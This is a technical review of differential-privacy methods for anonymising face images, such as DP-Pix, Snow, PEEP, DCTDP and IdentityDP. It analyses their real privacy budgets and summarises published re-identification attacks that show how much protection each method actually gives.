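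Laplace noise on an image already satisfies this definition. If the noise has scale λ, the allowed ratio is multiplied by e^(1/λ) for each grey level of total difference between two sets of block averages. Calling the guarantee metric privacy therefore adds no protection by itself, and the protection depends on how distance is measured. *FedXDS* (2026) uses the straight-line distance between images. But two photographs of Anna lit from opposite sides may be further apart in pixel values than photographs of Anna and Ben in the same light. *Perceptual Indistinguishability-Net (PI-Net)* (2021) instead measures the distance between latent codes, the numbers from which a generative model can recreate a face, so that it better reflects what the picture shows.

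Croft and colleagues also measure distance inside a generative model, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 100, the allowed ratio is 2.7 for two faces 0.01 apart and e^100 for two faces 1 apart. They consider the most distant pairs unimportant in practice because nobody interprets ordinary differential privacy by comparing two databases that differ in every record.

I find this analogy weak for faces.

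Metric privacy can hide Anna among people who look like her, but an attacker who knows the picture shows one of two very different-looking people may still be able to tell which one it is. Two faces that are far apart usually belong to different people, and the secret is which of them is in the picture. In contrast, the difference between two databases with entirely different records is not one person's secret.

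### Guarantees about people instead of pictures

Profile-based privacy compares people directly. Each person has a profile, which is the probability distribution of their photographs, including variation in angle and lighting. The publisher decides which pairs of profiles to protect. For each pair, Geumlek and Chaudhuri require that any output be at most e^ε times as likely for one person as for the other.

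Suppose Anna wears glasses in 60% of her photographs and Ben in 40% of his. Either answer to the glasses question is at most 1.5 times as likely for one of them as for the other, which is less than e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. The publisher can therefore release the true answer at ε = 0.5 without any noise. If the shares were 80% and 20%, the publisher would have to flip about 30% of the answers, compared with the 37.8% that local differential privacy requires.

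This saving depends on what the attacker knows. Geumlek and Chaudhuri assume that the attacker knows every profile but has no other information about the photograph. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who finds the original on social media. The ε values add up over independent photographs of one person, so ten pictures in a row with glasses are 1.5^10 ≈ 58 times as likely to be of Anna as of Ben. This addition rule does not apply if the publisher adds noise to the same photograph twice. The profiles also have to be public or harmless to reveal, which is a difficult condition to meet for faces.

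This approach could preserve much of the useful information in a dataset about posture, but less of what a face recogniser needs to learn the differences between profiles.

Mahloujifar and colleagues adapt the idea in *Privacy Blur*. They measure how far apart two people's noised pictures are with the Rényi divergence of order α:

$$D_\alpha(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb E_{z\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

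The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and a larger α gives more weight to outputs that are much more likely for one person than for the other. The definition requires every person to have at least N others for whom the divergence is at most ε in both directions, so Anna needs only N other people she could be confused with. A black box reduces the divergence to zero, pixelisation never increases it, and a Gaussian blur at full precision leaves it unchanged because the blur is reversible.

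N and ε depend on who is in the dataset and how their pictures vary, so Mahloujifar and colleagues say that no general guarantee is possible. For DP-Pix with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, they instead state a bound for two given people:

$$D_\alpha\le\frac{\alpha W_2^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the root-mean-square distance one person's pictures would have to move to match the other's. The bound holds for α up to 1 but can fail above that, because the average in W₂ gives little weight to rare, revealing pictures. Suppose each face is a single block. Anna's block always has the same value, while Ben's matches it in nine photographs out of ten and is brighter by 10σ in the tenth. Then W₂² is 10σ², and the bound for α = 2 is 20, but the true divergence is about 95. Replacing W₂ with the largest distance any picture has to move makes the bound valid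 for every α.

The noise in Meta's experiments is small by this measure. With σ = 0.04 and 48 values per face, the divergence at α = 2 between two people whose pictures never varied would be below 1 only if each value differed by no more than about 1.5 grey levels. Real photographs of a person vary, which can make two people's distributions overlap more. Mahloujifar and colleagues give no N or ε for a set of real faces, so a publisher cannot yet use their definition to work out how many people each face could be confused with.

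## Where in the image can the noise be added?

Noise that protects a whole face ruins the picture partly because it has to cover so many pixels. If a publisher describes a face with d numbers, each of which can vary over a range R, the sensitivity for any two faces is dR, and the Laplace mechanism adds noise to each number with a scale of

$$\lambda=\frac{dR}{\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0.5, the noise scale for an AT&T portrait with 10,304 pixels is 20,608 times the range from black to white. For a description with 128 numbers, it would be 256 times the range of each number, and for one with ten numbers, 20 times.

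Several mechanisms convert the photograph into a different numerical description, add noise to that description and convert the result back into a picture. The ideal description has few numbers, each capturing something important about the face. But the conversion can reveal the face if it uses parts of the original that get no noise, and it often depends on photographs of other people. Other mechanisms still work on pixels or blocks of pixels, but change how they treat them.

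### Keeping some pixels and replacing others

Snow sets a randomly chosen share p of the pixels to 127, the middle of the range, and leaves the rest unchanged. This satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy for single pixels, with δ = 1 − p, because a change to one pixel can affect the output only if Snow keeps that pixel, which happens with probability δ. But if two images differ in 16 pixels and Snow keeps half of each image, there is a 99.998% chance that it keeps at least one of the 16, which reveals the difference.

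Reilly and Fan note that δ would normally be about 1/n for an image of n pixels, which would turn all but one pixel of an AT&T portrait grey. They tested values between 0.1 and 0.8 instead. On their eye photographs, structural similarity was highest at δ = 0.1, when nine tenths of the pixels were grey. They attribute this to the simple structure of the photographs, so structural similarity can be misleading too.

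DP-Samp, which Reilly and Fan adapted from a method for video, also keeps some pixels exactly, but it fills the gaps by interpolating between them. It sorts the pixels into k clusters and picks the most common brightness value in each. The chosen values share the budget in proportion to how often they occur. If c pixels have a particular value and its share of the budget is εᵢ, DP-Samp keeps the largest number x of them for which

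$$\binom{c}{x}\Big/\binom{c-m}{x}\le e^{\varepsilon_i}$$

For m = 1 this simplifies to x ≤ c(1 − e^(−εᵢ)). Suppose an AT&T portrait has 48 chosen values, the default number, and each occurs in 100 pixels. With ε = 0.5, each value gets a budget of about 0.0104, and DP-Samp keeps one pixel per value, 48 in total. With m = 16 it would keep none.

The clustering step uses the original picture without any noise, and Reilly and Fan acknowledge that it is not private. The privacy guarantee for the sampling step is also incomplete, because the condition above compares only samples that both neighbouring images could produce. If DP-Samp keeps a pixel that differs between them, its exact value can rule out one of the two images. In the example, the chance of this is 1% for a given pixel, so the sampling needs an allowance δ of about that size. Image quality was also poor, with structural similarity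 below 0.6 at every ε that Reilly and Fan tried.

### Drawing pixel values at random

Croft and colleagues use the exponential mechanism, a standard differentially private way to pick one option from a list. It gives each candidate picture I′ a score q(I, I′) for how well it matches the original I, and draws one with probability proportional to e^(ε′q). They use structural similarity as the score, so candidates that look right to people are more likely to be drawn.

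A program cannot score every possible picture, since even a colour image of 10 × 10 pixels has 256³⁰⁰ versions. Croft and colleagues therefore treat small windows separately and allow only four brightness levels. A window of 3 × 3 blocks then has 4⁹ = 262,144 candidates in each colour channel. For n pixels, c channels, blocks b pixels wide and windows p blocks wide, they set

$$\varepsilon'=\frac{\varepsilon p^2b^2}{2nc}$$

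This is meant to cover any two images, however many pixels differ. For a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels in 16 × 16 blocks, ε′ is about 2.3% of ε. At ε = 0.5, the best candidate is at most 1.2% more likely than the worst, so the result is close to a uniform draw from all 262,144 candidates.

The results look better with much larger budgets. With 16 × 16 blocks and ε below 1,000, Croft and colleagues found clearly higher structural similarity than with Laplace noise. But structural similarity is also the score that guides the draw. When they compared the mechanisms at equal re-identification risk with 4 × 4 blocks, Laplace noise had the lower mean squared error.

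In this method, every part of the original image goes through a random mechanism. The formula assumes that structural similarity lies between 0 and 1, but it can be negative, for instance when a candidate swaps light and dark. Unless the program sets negative scores to zero, the real ε could be nearly twice the stated one. Windows of 3 × 3 blocks cover only 36 of the 64 blocks in an 8 × 8 grid. The other 28 get Laplace noise under the rule that Croft and colleagues give for leftover rows and columns.

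### Smaller blocks for people

*A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (Liu, 2025) keeps the noisy block averages of DP-Pix but varies the block size. A segmentation program first finds the people in the picture. The method then uses large blocks for the background and smaller ones for the people, to preserve their outlines for uses such as monitoring elderly people at home.

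The same ε applies across the whole image, so the smaller blocks need much more noise, as in DP-Pix. Using two block sizes does not raise the total ε, because each changed pixel uses at most ε/m of the privacy budget in either region.

The map that separates people from background is made from the original picture without added noise, so the block sizes in the output reveal roughly where a person's outline runs. If two neighbouring images lead to different maps, their outputs have different grids and an attacker can tell them apart. The privacy guarantee therefore holds only between images with the same map, or if the map is already public.

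Liu also saves storage by keeping only the noisy averages, the map and the dimensions, from which a program can rebuild the picture. Running DP-Pix in parallel on a graphics processor made it 31.5 times as fast on one set of high-resolution videos.

### Dividing the budget between bits

Laplace noise has the same scale at every pixel, but a publisher can give more of the privacy budget to the numbers that matter most. If number j has range Rⱼ and budget εⱼ, its noise has scale Rⱼ/εⱼ, and the guarantee for the whole description is the sum of the budgets.

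LDP-Slicing, by Cao and colleagues, adds noise to the individual bits of each pixel. Each pixel has 24 bits, eight for luma (roughly brightness) and eight for each of two colour channels. A bit with privacy budget εⱼ keeps its value with probability e^(εⱼ)/(e^(εⱼ) + 1) and flips otherwise. If the 24 bits shared the default budget of 20 equally, each would get 0.83 and flip 30% of the time. However, flipping the top bit of a luma value changes it by 128 grey levels, while flipping the bottom bit changes it by only one.

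Cao and colleagues therefore give bit b of channel c a weight W, which is 2^(b−1) for the colour channels and four times that for luma. They look for the budgets that minimise the sum of W/ε over all 24 bits. The solution makes each budget proportional to the square root of the weight:

$$\varepsilon_{c,b}=\varepsilon_{\text{total}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{W_{c,b}}}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\sqrt{W_{i,j}}}$$

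The square roots of the 24 weights add up to about 144.9. The square root of the top luma bit's weight is 22.6, so its budget is 20 × 22.6/144.9 ≈ 3.12. The example in the table is a pixel whose luma value is 150, or 10010110 in binary, before any bits are flipped.

| Worth of the bit | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit in 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
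| Budget | 3.12 | 2.21 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Chance of a flip | 4.2% | 9.9% | 17.3% | 24.9% | 31.4% | 36.5% | 40.4% | 43.1% |

A pixel value of 150 becomes 22 if only the top bit flips. The average result is 153, with a standard deviation of 35 grey levels. Equal budgets would give a standard deviation of 68, so the uneven division removes about half of the noise in luma for the same total budget. If the total budget for the pixel were 1 instead of 20, even the top luma bit would flip 46% of the time.

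How well the noise hides the difference between two luma values depends on which bits differ in their binary forms. The values 127 and 128 look the same to the eye but differ in all eight bits, so a given output can be up to e^10 times as likely for one as for the other. For black (0) and mid-grey (128), which differ only in the top bit, the maximum ratio is e^3.12. Someone looking at the noised pixel can therefore tell 127 from 128 more easily than black from mid-grey.

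Cao and colleagues measure image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10·log₁₀(255²/mean squared error) in decibels, where higher is better. LDP-Slicing reaches only 7.6 dB at a budget of 20 per pixel and 9.9 dB at 58, or typical errors of about 106 and 81 grey levels. At 58, the flips add noise to luma with a standard deviation of only about 6 levels. Most of the error at that budget comes from removing the coarse shading before adding the noise, so PSNR is a poor measure of how much noise the picture contains.

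### Frequency coefficients with learned budgets

DCTDP, a method from 2022, leaves the division of the budget to training. Ji, Wang and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition with Learnable Privacy Budgets in Frequency Domain*, start from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It describes a block of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 coefficients, one for the average brightness and the others for patterns of increasing fineness. The procedure has five steps:

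1. Enlarge the face eightfold in each direction, so that every original pixel gets a block of its own.
2. Compute the 64 coefficients of each block for luma and the two colour channels.
3. Discard the average of each block, called the DC coefficient. This leaves 189 coefficients per original pixel.
4. Give each coefficient a share of the total budget.
5. Add Laplace noise with scale Rⱼ/εⱼ to each coefficient, where Rⱼ is the gap between its smallest and largest values in large collections of faces.

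In the fourth step, each coefficient has an adjustable parameter, and a softmax function turns these parameters into positive shares of the total budget that add up to one. The shares start out equal, and training then adjusts them together with a face recogniser to reduce the recogniser's errors. Because the total budget is fixed, a coefficient can get less noise only if others get more.

Ji and colleagues found that the DC coefficients hold 91.6% of the energy of a face image, but that recognition hardly depends on them. They regard removing these coefficients as practically irreversible. This may overstate the protection, because if the enlargement blends neighbouring pixels smoothly, the remaining coefficients record how brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Without noise, someone could add up these changes across the picture and recover everything except its overall brightness,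 so most of the protection would have to come from the noise.

In DCTDP, a coefficient with the recommended average budget of 0.5 gets heavy noise, with a scale of twice the coefficient's full range. But DCTDP describes a face with 63 times as many numbers as the original picture has, instead of looking for a compact description. Neighbouring coefficients largely repeat one another, so a network can average out much of the noise. The budget for the whole image is the sum of the budgets of all these coefficients.

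The ranges and the budget shares come from unprotected photographs of other people. If a new face has a coefficient outside the measured range, the noise is too small for the stated guarantee. A publisher could prevent this by clipping every coefficient to its range before adding the noise.

### Singular values

DP-SVD, another of Fan's methods, describes a greyscale picture as a sum of simple patterns. The singular value decomposition writes any picture I as

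$$I=\sum_j s_j\,u_jv_j^{T}$$

Multiplying uⱼ, a column of numbers, by vⱼ, a row, gives a pattern that covers the whole picture. The singular value sⱼ is the weight of that pattern. DP-SVD keeps the i largest weights, adds noise to them and rebuilds the picture with the original patterns. Reilly and Fan use i = 4 for the AT&T faces.

The method treats the i weights as one point and moves it at random. The probability density of moving from the true point x₀ to another point x is proportional to e^(−εd), where d is the straight-line distance between them. This gives metric privacy for the weights. The average distance moved is i/ε, or 8 for i = 4 and ε = 0.5. Keeping more patterns preserves more detail but also increases the noise.

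Here ε has units, so its meaning depends on how the program stores brightness. For a portrait in a uniform grey of 100, the largest singular value is about 10,150 if pixels run from 0 to 255, and changing the weights by 8 would be invisible. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that value is about 40, and the same change is substantial.

The bigger problem is that the patterns have no noise. In an AT&T portrait, the four columns and four rows contain 816 exact numbers from the original, and only the four weights are noisy. Anyone can decompose the published picture again and recover the patterns, apart from small errors caused by rounding and clipping. If two people's portraits have different patterns, no amount of noise on the weights makes the portraits indistinguishable. Croft and colleagues point out this possible leak and note that nobody had investigated it. Reilly and Fan measured high structural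 similarity for DP-SVD at larger values of ε, but because of the unprotected patterns, this result can't be fairly compared with those for DP-Pix, which adds noise to every number it publishes.

### Eigenface coefficients

Eigenfaces also describe a picture as a weighted sum of patterns, but the patterns come from a collection of faces. A program finds the average face and then the directions in which the faces vary most. Each direction is itself a picture, called an eigenface. The program can then approximate a face as the average plus some amount of each eigenface, so it needs to store only these amounts for each face.

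*Privacy Preserving Face Recognition Utilizing Differential Privacy* (Chamikara, Bertok and colleagues, 2020) introduced PEEP, which adds noise to the coefficients that describe a photograph. PEEP shrinks each photograph to 47 × 62 pixels and describes it with, for example, 128 coefficients instead of 2,914 pixel values. It then scales the coefficients to run from 0 to 1 and adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε to each.

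This scale is correct for one coefficient, but two faces can differ in all 128. The sensitivity is then 128, so a stated ε of 8 amounts to 1,024 for the whole face. Achieving an ε of 8 for the whole face would require a noise scale of 16, which is 16 times the full range of each coefficient. PEEP uses a scale of 0.125. Chamikara and colleagues recognise that the sensitivity of the whole vector is larger than 1, although they calculate it as a straight-line distance, which gives √128 ≈ 11.3. They use 1 because a much larger value could drastically reduce the usefulness of the data.

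Turning noisy coefficients back into a picture also requires the average face and the eigenfaces. PEEP computes these from the photographs in the collection without adding noise, so they can reveal something about the people in it. For large collections, several computers each process part of the photographs and send a central computer their average face and a table of how the pixels vary together, also without noise. Computing the eigenfaces from a separate public collection would avoid the problem, but they might describe the private faces less well.

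### Noise in the code of a generative model

A generative model can turn almost any code into a realistic face, so adding noise to the code changes who appears in the picture without making it grainy. *Differentially Private Imaging via Latent Space Manipulation* (Li and Clifton, 2021) uses StyleGAN, a network that generates a face from a code of 9,216 numbers (18 × 512). To find the code for a photograph, the program starts with a random code and adjusts it until the generated face is close to the photograph, as measured by another network.

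The possible range of each number is hard to work out, so Li and Clifton measure it on 3,500 public faces. They clip the new face's code to these limits before adding noise, which makes the sensitivity certain even for an unusual picture. With equal shares of the budget, each number then gets Laplace noise with a scale of 9,216R/ε. The program clips the result to the same limits and generates the new face. (The algorithm as printed multiplies R by the number's share of the budget where the proof requires dividing by it. With equal shares, a program that followed it literally would add 85 million times too little noise.)

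At ε = 1, the noise is so wide that nearly all of the 9,216 numbers land on one of their two limits, almost at random. At ε = 9,216, the noise scale equals the range, and a number that starts in the middle still has a 61% chance of landing on a limit. Narrower limits give better-looking faces because they reduce the range and therefore the noise. Li and Clifton tried cutting off the most extreme quarter of the values at each end. However, narrower limits also lose more of the original, and the output becomes more like an average member of the public collection. When Li and Clifton ran a photograph of a dog through the program, it produced a distorted human face.

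Unlike DP-SVD, this method adds noise to all the information about the face that it passes from the original to the output. But the guarantee covers only the new face, so it does not protect the people whose photographs were used to train StyleGAN. Li and Clifton assume that those photographs are public and do not include the person they want to hide. The method also leaves everything outside the cropped face unchanged.

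Croft and colleagues add noise in a similar way, but their generative network has a separate input for each person it was trained on. To hide someone new, they first approximate that person as a weighted mixture of the people in the training data. They then add noise to the facial features in the network's second layer. Expression, and in one version gender, enters through a separate input without noise. This keeps the chosen attributes clear in the output but also reveals them exactly.

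*IdentityDP* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2021) keeps much more of the original image by adding Laplace noise only to an embedding of the face. A pretrained recogniser computes this embedding, and a second network computes eight levels of attribute maps, which describe the pose, expression, lighting and background. A third network then combines the noisy embedding with the original attribute maps.

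Wen and colleagues set the noise by taking the largest difference between the embeddings of any two test images as the sensitivity. For embeddings of 512 numbers, scaled to length one, the absolute differences between two unrelated faces typically add up to about 25. At ε = 6, the setting used in their comparisons, the noise on each number then has a scale of at least 4, while the number itself is typically about 0.04. Almost nothing of the original embedding remains, so any likeness in the output has to come from the attribute maps.

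The finished picture still looks quite a lot like the original. On a set of celebrity portraits, the PSNR was 24.6 dB and the structural similarity 0.86, compared with 14.4 dB and 0.55 for strong Gaussian noise on the pixels. Wen and colleagues mention that unusual hairstyles, beards and glasses remain. They argue that the finished picture has the same privacy guarantee as the noisy embedding, but the guarantee covers only the embedding, because the attribute maps come directly from the original photograph.

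### What the budgets add up to

In some of these methods, ε applies to each pixel or coefficient, and in others to a whole description. The table gives ε for any two faces, using settings from the original papers or from Reilly and Fan's tests.

| Method | Noisy values per face | Stated ε | ε for any two faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEEP | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Li and Clifton | 9,216 | 9,216 | 9,216 |
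| LDP-Slicing | 301,056 bits | 20 per pixel | 250,880 |
| DCTDP | 2,370,816 | 0.5 on average per coefficient | 1,185,408 |
| IdentityDP | 512 | 6 | No finite value |
| DP-SVD | 4 | 0.5 per unit of distance | No finite value |

The totals for PEEP and DCTDP assume that the eigenfaces and ranges are public and that the coefficients stay within their ranges. DCTDP has the largest finite total, although its stated ε is the smallest number in the table, tied with DP-SVD's, which is in different units. Only PEEP adds noise to fewer numbers than IdentityDP and DP-SVD, but these two have no finite total because they copy other information about the face directly into the output.

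## Can people still be identified from noised faces?

When ε for two different faces is in the hundreds, the guarantee does not rule out an attacker identifying nearly everyone, but a real attacker may not be able to. Researchers have to test this by adding noise to photographs of known people, giving them to a recogniser and counting how often it picks the right person. The count depends on the amount of noise, how the attacker has prepared the recogniser, how many people it has to choose between and how many blocks cover the face.

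### How attackers prepare

The weakest attacker takes a recogniser trained only on clean faces and runs it on the noised ones. If the recogniser fails, that is weak evidence that the faces are private. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a publisher who cuts every face into blocks and shuffles them in the same order each time. An ordinary recogniser fails on these pictures, but anyone who works out the order can restore the original image.

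A parrot attack is stronger because the attacker applies the same noise method to the faces the recogniser learns from. Some attackers noise only the gallery of labelled faces and use a network that someone else trained on clean photographs. Others also retrain the network on noised faces, which can belong to people they aren't trying to identify.

An attacker can also try to remove the noise first. They train a separate network on pairs of clean and noised versions of the same face until it can turn noised faces into something close to clean ones, then run an ordinary recogniser on the result. In principle, a parrot attacker, who trains a recogniser directly on noised faces, could do just as well without this step, because a good enough network could learn to do both the noise removal and the recognition. In practice, removing the noise first can help a lot, because the attacker can then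 reuse recognisers already trained on large collections of clean faces.

Hanisch and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on anonymising faces, voices, gait and other biometric data. Only 8 of them trained the recogniser on anonymised data, and only 12 tried more than one recogniser.

### Pixelisation without noise

McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, ran parrot attacks on pixelised faces. They pixelised a whole dataset, trained a small neural network on one part of it and tested the network on the rest. They used eight photographs of each of the 40 people in the AT&T database for training and two for testing. They also used FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities from online articles, with about 115 photographs per person for training and ten for testing. The table shows the share of test photographs for which the network's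 first guess was right.

| Dataset | Guessing | Clean | 4 × 4 blocks | 8 × 8 blocks | 16 × 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T (40 people) | 2.5% | 95.0% | 96.25% | 95.0% | 96.25% |
| FaceScrub (530 people) | 0.19% | 75.5% | 69.9% | 65.3% | 57.6% |

Pixelising the AT&T portraits made no measurable difference to how often people were correctly identified. The two accuracies, 95% and 96.25%, differ by one photograph, since they correspond to 76 and 77 correct answers out of 80. A portrait reduced to 42 grey squares still held enough information to tell 40 people apart.

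The FaceScrub pictures are larger, so 16 × 16 blocks leave a grid of 14 × 14 squares. The network's accuracy still fell by 18 percentage points, probably because it had to choose between many more people in more varied photographs. McPherson and colleagues consider this the more indicative test. The network was right about 300 times as often as random guessing would be, and the right person was among its first five guesses 72% of the time. A better network would presumably identify more people, since this one identified only three quarters of the clean faces.

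They also tested P3, a photo-sharing system that withholds the average of each 8 × 8 block and all the larger frequency coefficients. People can hardly make out a face in the images P3 publishes, but at P3's strictest setting the network still identified 83.75% of the AT&T photographs and 17.4% of those in FaceScrub. This supports the suspicion that discarding averages, as DCTDP does before it adds noise, gives little protection by itself.

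### DP-Pix on 40 people

Fan repeated the AT&T test with DP-Pix, using the same kind of network and the same split of eight training and two test photographs per person. The blocks were 16 × 16 pixels and m was 16. For each ε, Fan noised all the photographs and trained a new network on them. The range in the last column is a 95% confidence interval for a sample of 80 photographs.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise on each block | Right answers out of 80 | Share identified | Range |
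|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 225 | 3 | 3.75% | 1–10% |
| 0.3 | 75 | 15 | 18.75% | 12–29% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 35 | 43.75% | 33–55% |
| 1 | 22.5 | 62 | 77.5% | 67–85% |
| No noise | 0 | 77 | 96.25% | 90–99% |

Fan took the last row from McPherson and colleagues instead of running that test again. Even so, the difference between that row and the result for ε = 0.5 is far too large to be chance, so the noise clearly made this attack harder. But 35 right answers is still many more than the two that guessing would give.

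At ε = 0.1 the attack did little better than guessing, and Fan concludes that DP-Pix is very hard to breach at this setting. But the sample is too small to rule out a success rate of 10%, four times the rate expected from guessing. The network had also learned from only 320 noised photographs, and an attacker who knows more can do better. Suppose an attacker has the original portraits of Anna and Ben, which differ by 30 grey levels in each of the 42 blocks, and wants to know which one a publisher noised at ε = 0.1. If the attacker chooses the portrait more likely to have produced the noised picture, the choice is right about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

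### Why a later comparison found different rates

Reilly and Fan ran the same kind of attack on the same database and identified 10% of the DP-Pix photographs at ε = 0.1 and 68% at ε = 0.5. These rates are much higher than Fan's, but Reilly and Fan used smaller blocks for these faces (4 × 4 pixels), so each portrait had 644 blocks instead of 42.

They do not state the value of m for this test. One of their sample pictures for another method used m = 1, which would make sense here too. With m = 1, each 4 × 4 block would get as much noise as each of Fan's 16 × 16 blocks with m = 16, because the noise scale depends on m/b², which is 1/16 in both cases. But 16 small blocks fit into the area of one large block, and an attacker who averages them reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of four.

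| ε | Noise over a 16 × 16 area, large blocks | Noise over the same area, small blocks with m = 1 | Identified, large blocks | Identified, small blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 225 | 56 | 3.75% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 11 | 43.75% | 68% |
| 1 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 77.5% | 68% |

If m had been 16, the noise over the same area at ε = 0.5 would have had a standard deviation of about 180 before clipping. That is nearly as much as in Fan's test at ε = 0.1, where the network identified 3 of 80 photographs correctly, so a rate of 68% would be very surprising. With m = 1, the same ε also gives a different guarantee in each study, because the total for two different faces is 16 times as high as in Fan's test.

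Reilly and Fan identified fewer people than Fan at ε = 1, probably because their network was worse. The smaller blocks do not explain the difference. At ε = 10, where little noise remains, their network identified 81% of the photographs, while McPherson and colleagues had identified 96.25% with plain 4 × 4 pixelisation. Reilly and Fan's percentages also come from only 80 photographs each.

For DP-Samp, which keeps some exact pixels and fills in the rest, the rate rose from 35% at ε = 0.5 to 83% at ε = 10. For DP-SVD, it stayed between 56% and 63% for every ε from 0.1 to 10, and fell to 3% at ε = 0.05. Reilly and Fan consider the flat rate an advantage of DP-SVD. However, an attacker could extract the almost unchanged patterns that DP-SVD publishes and ignore the noisy weights, so even the 3% may reflect the limits of this network more than the strength of the protection.

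### What a median filter can undo

Reilly and Fan also tested Snow, which keeps a share δ of the pixels and turns the rest grey. For photographs of eyes, they used an existing iris recognition program that had never been given noised pictures. From 2,400 photographs of 60 people, they set aside two clean ones of each person as references. The program turned each remaining photograph into a binary code and accepted it if fewer than 35% of the bits differed from one of that person's references. The program was therefore verifying a given identity and did not have to find the person among the 60.

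They then repeated the test after applying a 3 × 3 median filter to the noised pictures. For the AT&T faces, they trained a network on the pictures as before, with and without the filter.

| Share of pixels kept (δ) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes accepted | 0% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Eyes accepted after filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| Faces identified | 23% | 75% | 86% | 85% | 91% |
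| Faces identified after filter | 4% | 9% | 54% | 81% | 91% |

The rise from 10% to 77% at δ = 0.8 did not change the formal guarantee. But it was already nearly worthless, since δ = 0.8 means Snow publishes each pixel unchanged with 80% probability.

The filter works when most pixels remain. In a smooth area that is brighter than mid-grey, the filter's output, the middle of nine values, is grey only if at least five of the nine pixels are grey. At δ = 0.8 the chance of this is 2%, so the grey specks nearly all disappear. At δ = 0.5 it is 50%, and the filter turns half the area grey. This would explain why the filter made faces much harder to identify at that setting. An attacker would leave it out, so the relevant identification rate at δ = 0.5 is the 75% without the filter, not the 9% with it.

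At δ = 0.8, the filter greatly helped the iris program but didn't help the face network, which had been trained on noised pictures and could already recognize faces despite the specks. The iris program accepted no DP-Pix photographs at any ε up to 10, and Reilly and Fan describe DP-Pix as resistant to this attack. But on faces, where they trained the network on noised pictures, the attack succeeded in more than 80% of cases at ε = 5 and ε = 10.

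### Retraining a modern recogniser

Hanisch and colleagues tested noised faces on a larger scale, using 8 to 20 pictures each of 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Their main recogniser was the widely used ArcFace, and they also tried several others. The gallery always contained noised faces in this comparison. They also retrained one version of ArcFace on noised faces of 9,000 other people.

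Retraining made identification much more accurate. Networks trained only on clean faces stayed below 30% accuracy for DP-Pix and Snow, even though the gallery was noised. The retrained ArcFace reached between 30% and 60% for DP-Pix and above 60% for Snow. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

Hanisch and colleagues ran DP-Pix on colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, with ε = 2, m = 16 and blocks of 12 × 12 pixels. Each block average gets noise with a standard deviation of about 20 grey levels. This is close to Fan's noise at ε = 1, but each picture has 361 blocks instead of 42. If all three colour channels received the full ε of 2, the total ε for a change of 16 pixels was 6. They acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not carry over to their colour version.

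The reported Snow setting is 0.01, which could be the share of pixels that Snow keeps or the share it turns grey. The low accuracy of the ordinary recognisers fits the first reading better, because a clean picture with one grey pixel in a hundred should be easy to recognise. On that reading, the retrained recogniser identified most people from about 500 scattered pixels, whereas on the second its result is unremarkable.

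The best recogniser for clean faces was not always the best for noised ones. A simple method based on eigenfaces had the lowest accuracy on clean pictures but did better on DP-Pix than most of the modern recognisers trained only on clean faces. A publisher who tests with only one leading recogniser could therefore underestimate the risk of re-identification.

Training on more noised pictures did not always help the attacker. With pictures noised by Snow, a recogniser did better when three quarters of its training pictures were noised than when all of them were. Hanisch and colleagues found the same in some tests on noised recordings of how people walk, and conclude that, past a tipping point, more noisy data impairs training.

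Fully retraining a recogniser can undo nearly all of the protection. The recogniser that Cao and colleagues (2026) retrained for LDP-Slicing was almost as accurate on pairs of noised faces as on pairs of clean ones.

### Removing the noise with a neural network

Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022), in *Fantômas*, studied an attacker who tries to restore the clean face. They trained a network on pairs of clean and anonymised pictures of 4,500 people, again from CelebA. They then used it to restore anonymised faces of 300 other people, and gave the results to four ordinary recognisers to match against clean photographs. The attacker must be able to run clean photographs through the anonymisation method, but does not need to know how it works.

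Of the 15 methods tested, 11 were at least partly reversible, including DP-Pix and Snow. This means that the faces a network restored were easier to identify than the anonymised ones, though not necessarily exact copies of the originals. A restored face combines what was left in the anonymised picture with what the network has learned about faces in general.

Identification was almost as successful on faces with half their pixels greyed by Snow as on clean faces. DP-Samp had very little effect. The DP-Pix settings were lenient (ε = 5, m = 16 and 12 × 12 blocks), and the noise added to each block average had a standard deviation of only about 8 grey levels. This test therefore provides little evidence about DP-Pix with a small ε.

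Ordinary Gaussian noise was also partly reversible, even with a standard deviation of 200 on every pixel. A likelier reason than the one Todt and colleagues give is that neighbouring pixels in a face are similar and their noise is independent, so averaging reduces the noise. Before clipping, averaging over 8 × 8 pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 200 to 25. Todt and colleagues attribute the results for both Gaussian noise and Snow to pixels left unchanged, but only Snow leaves a meaningful number of pixels unchanged, since Gaussian noise changes practically every one.

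Averaging helps an attacker much less against DP-Pix, because every pixel in a block gets the same noise value. The attacker has to combine whole blocks, and when the blocks are large there are few to combine.

Noising the gallery worked better than restoring the face first for black bars over the eyes and for three methods that replace or average faces. Todt and colleagues suspect that wrongly restored features mislead a recogniser more than missing ones. They compared restoration only with networks trained on clean faces, so their results do not show whether restoration would also beat a fully retrained recogniser like the one Hanisch and colleagues used.

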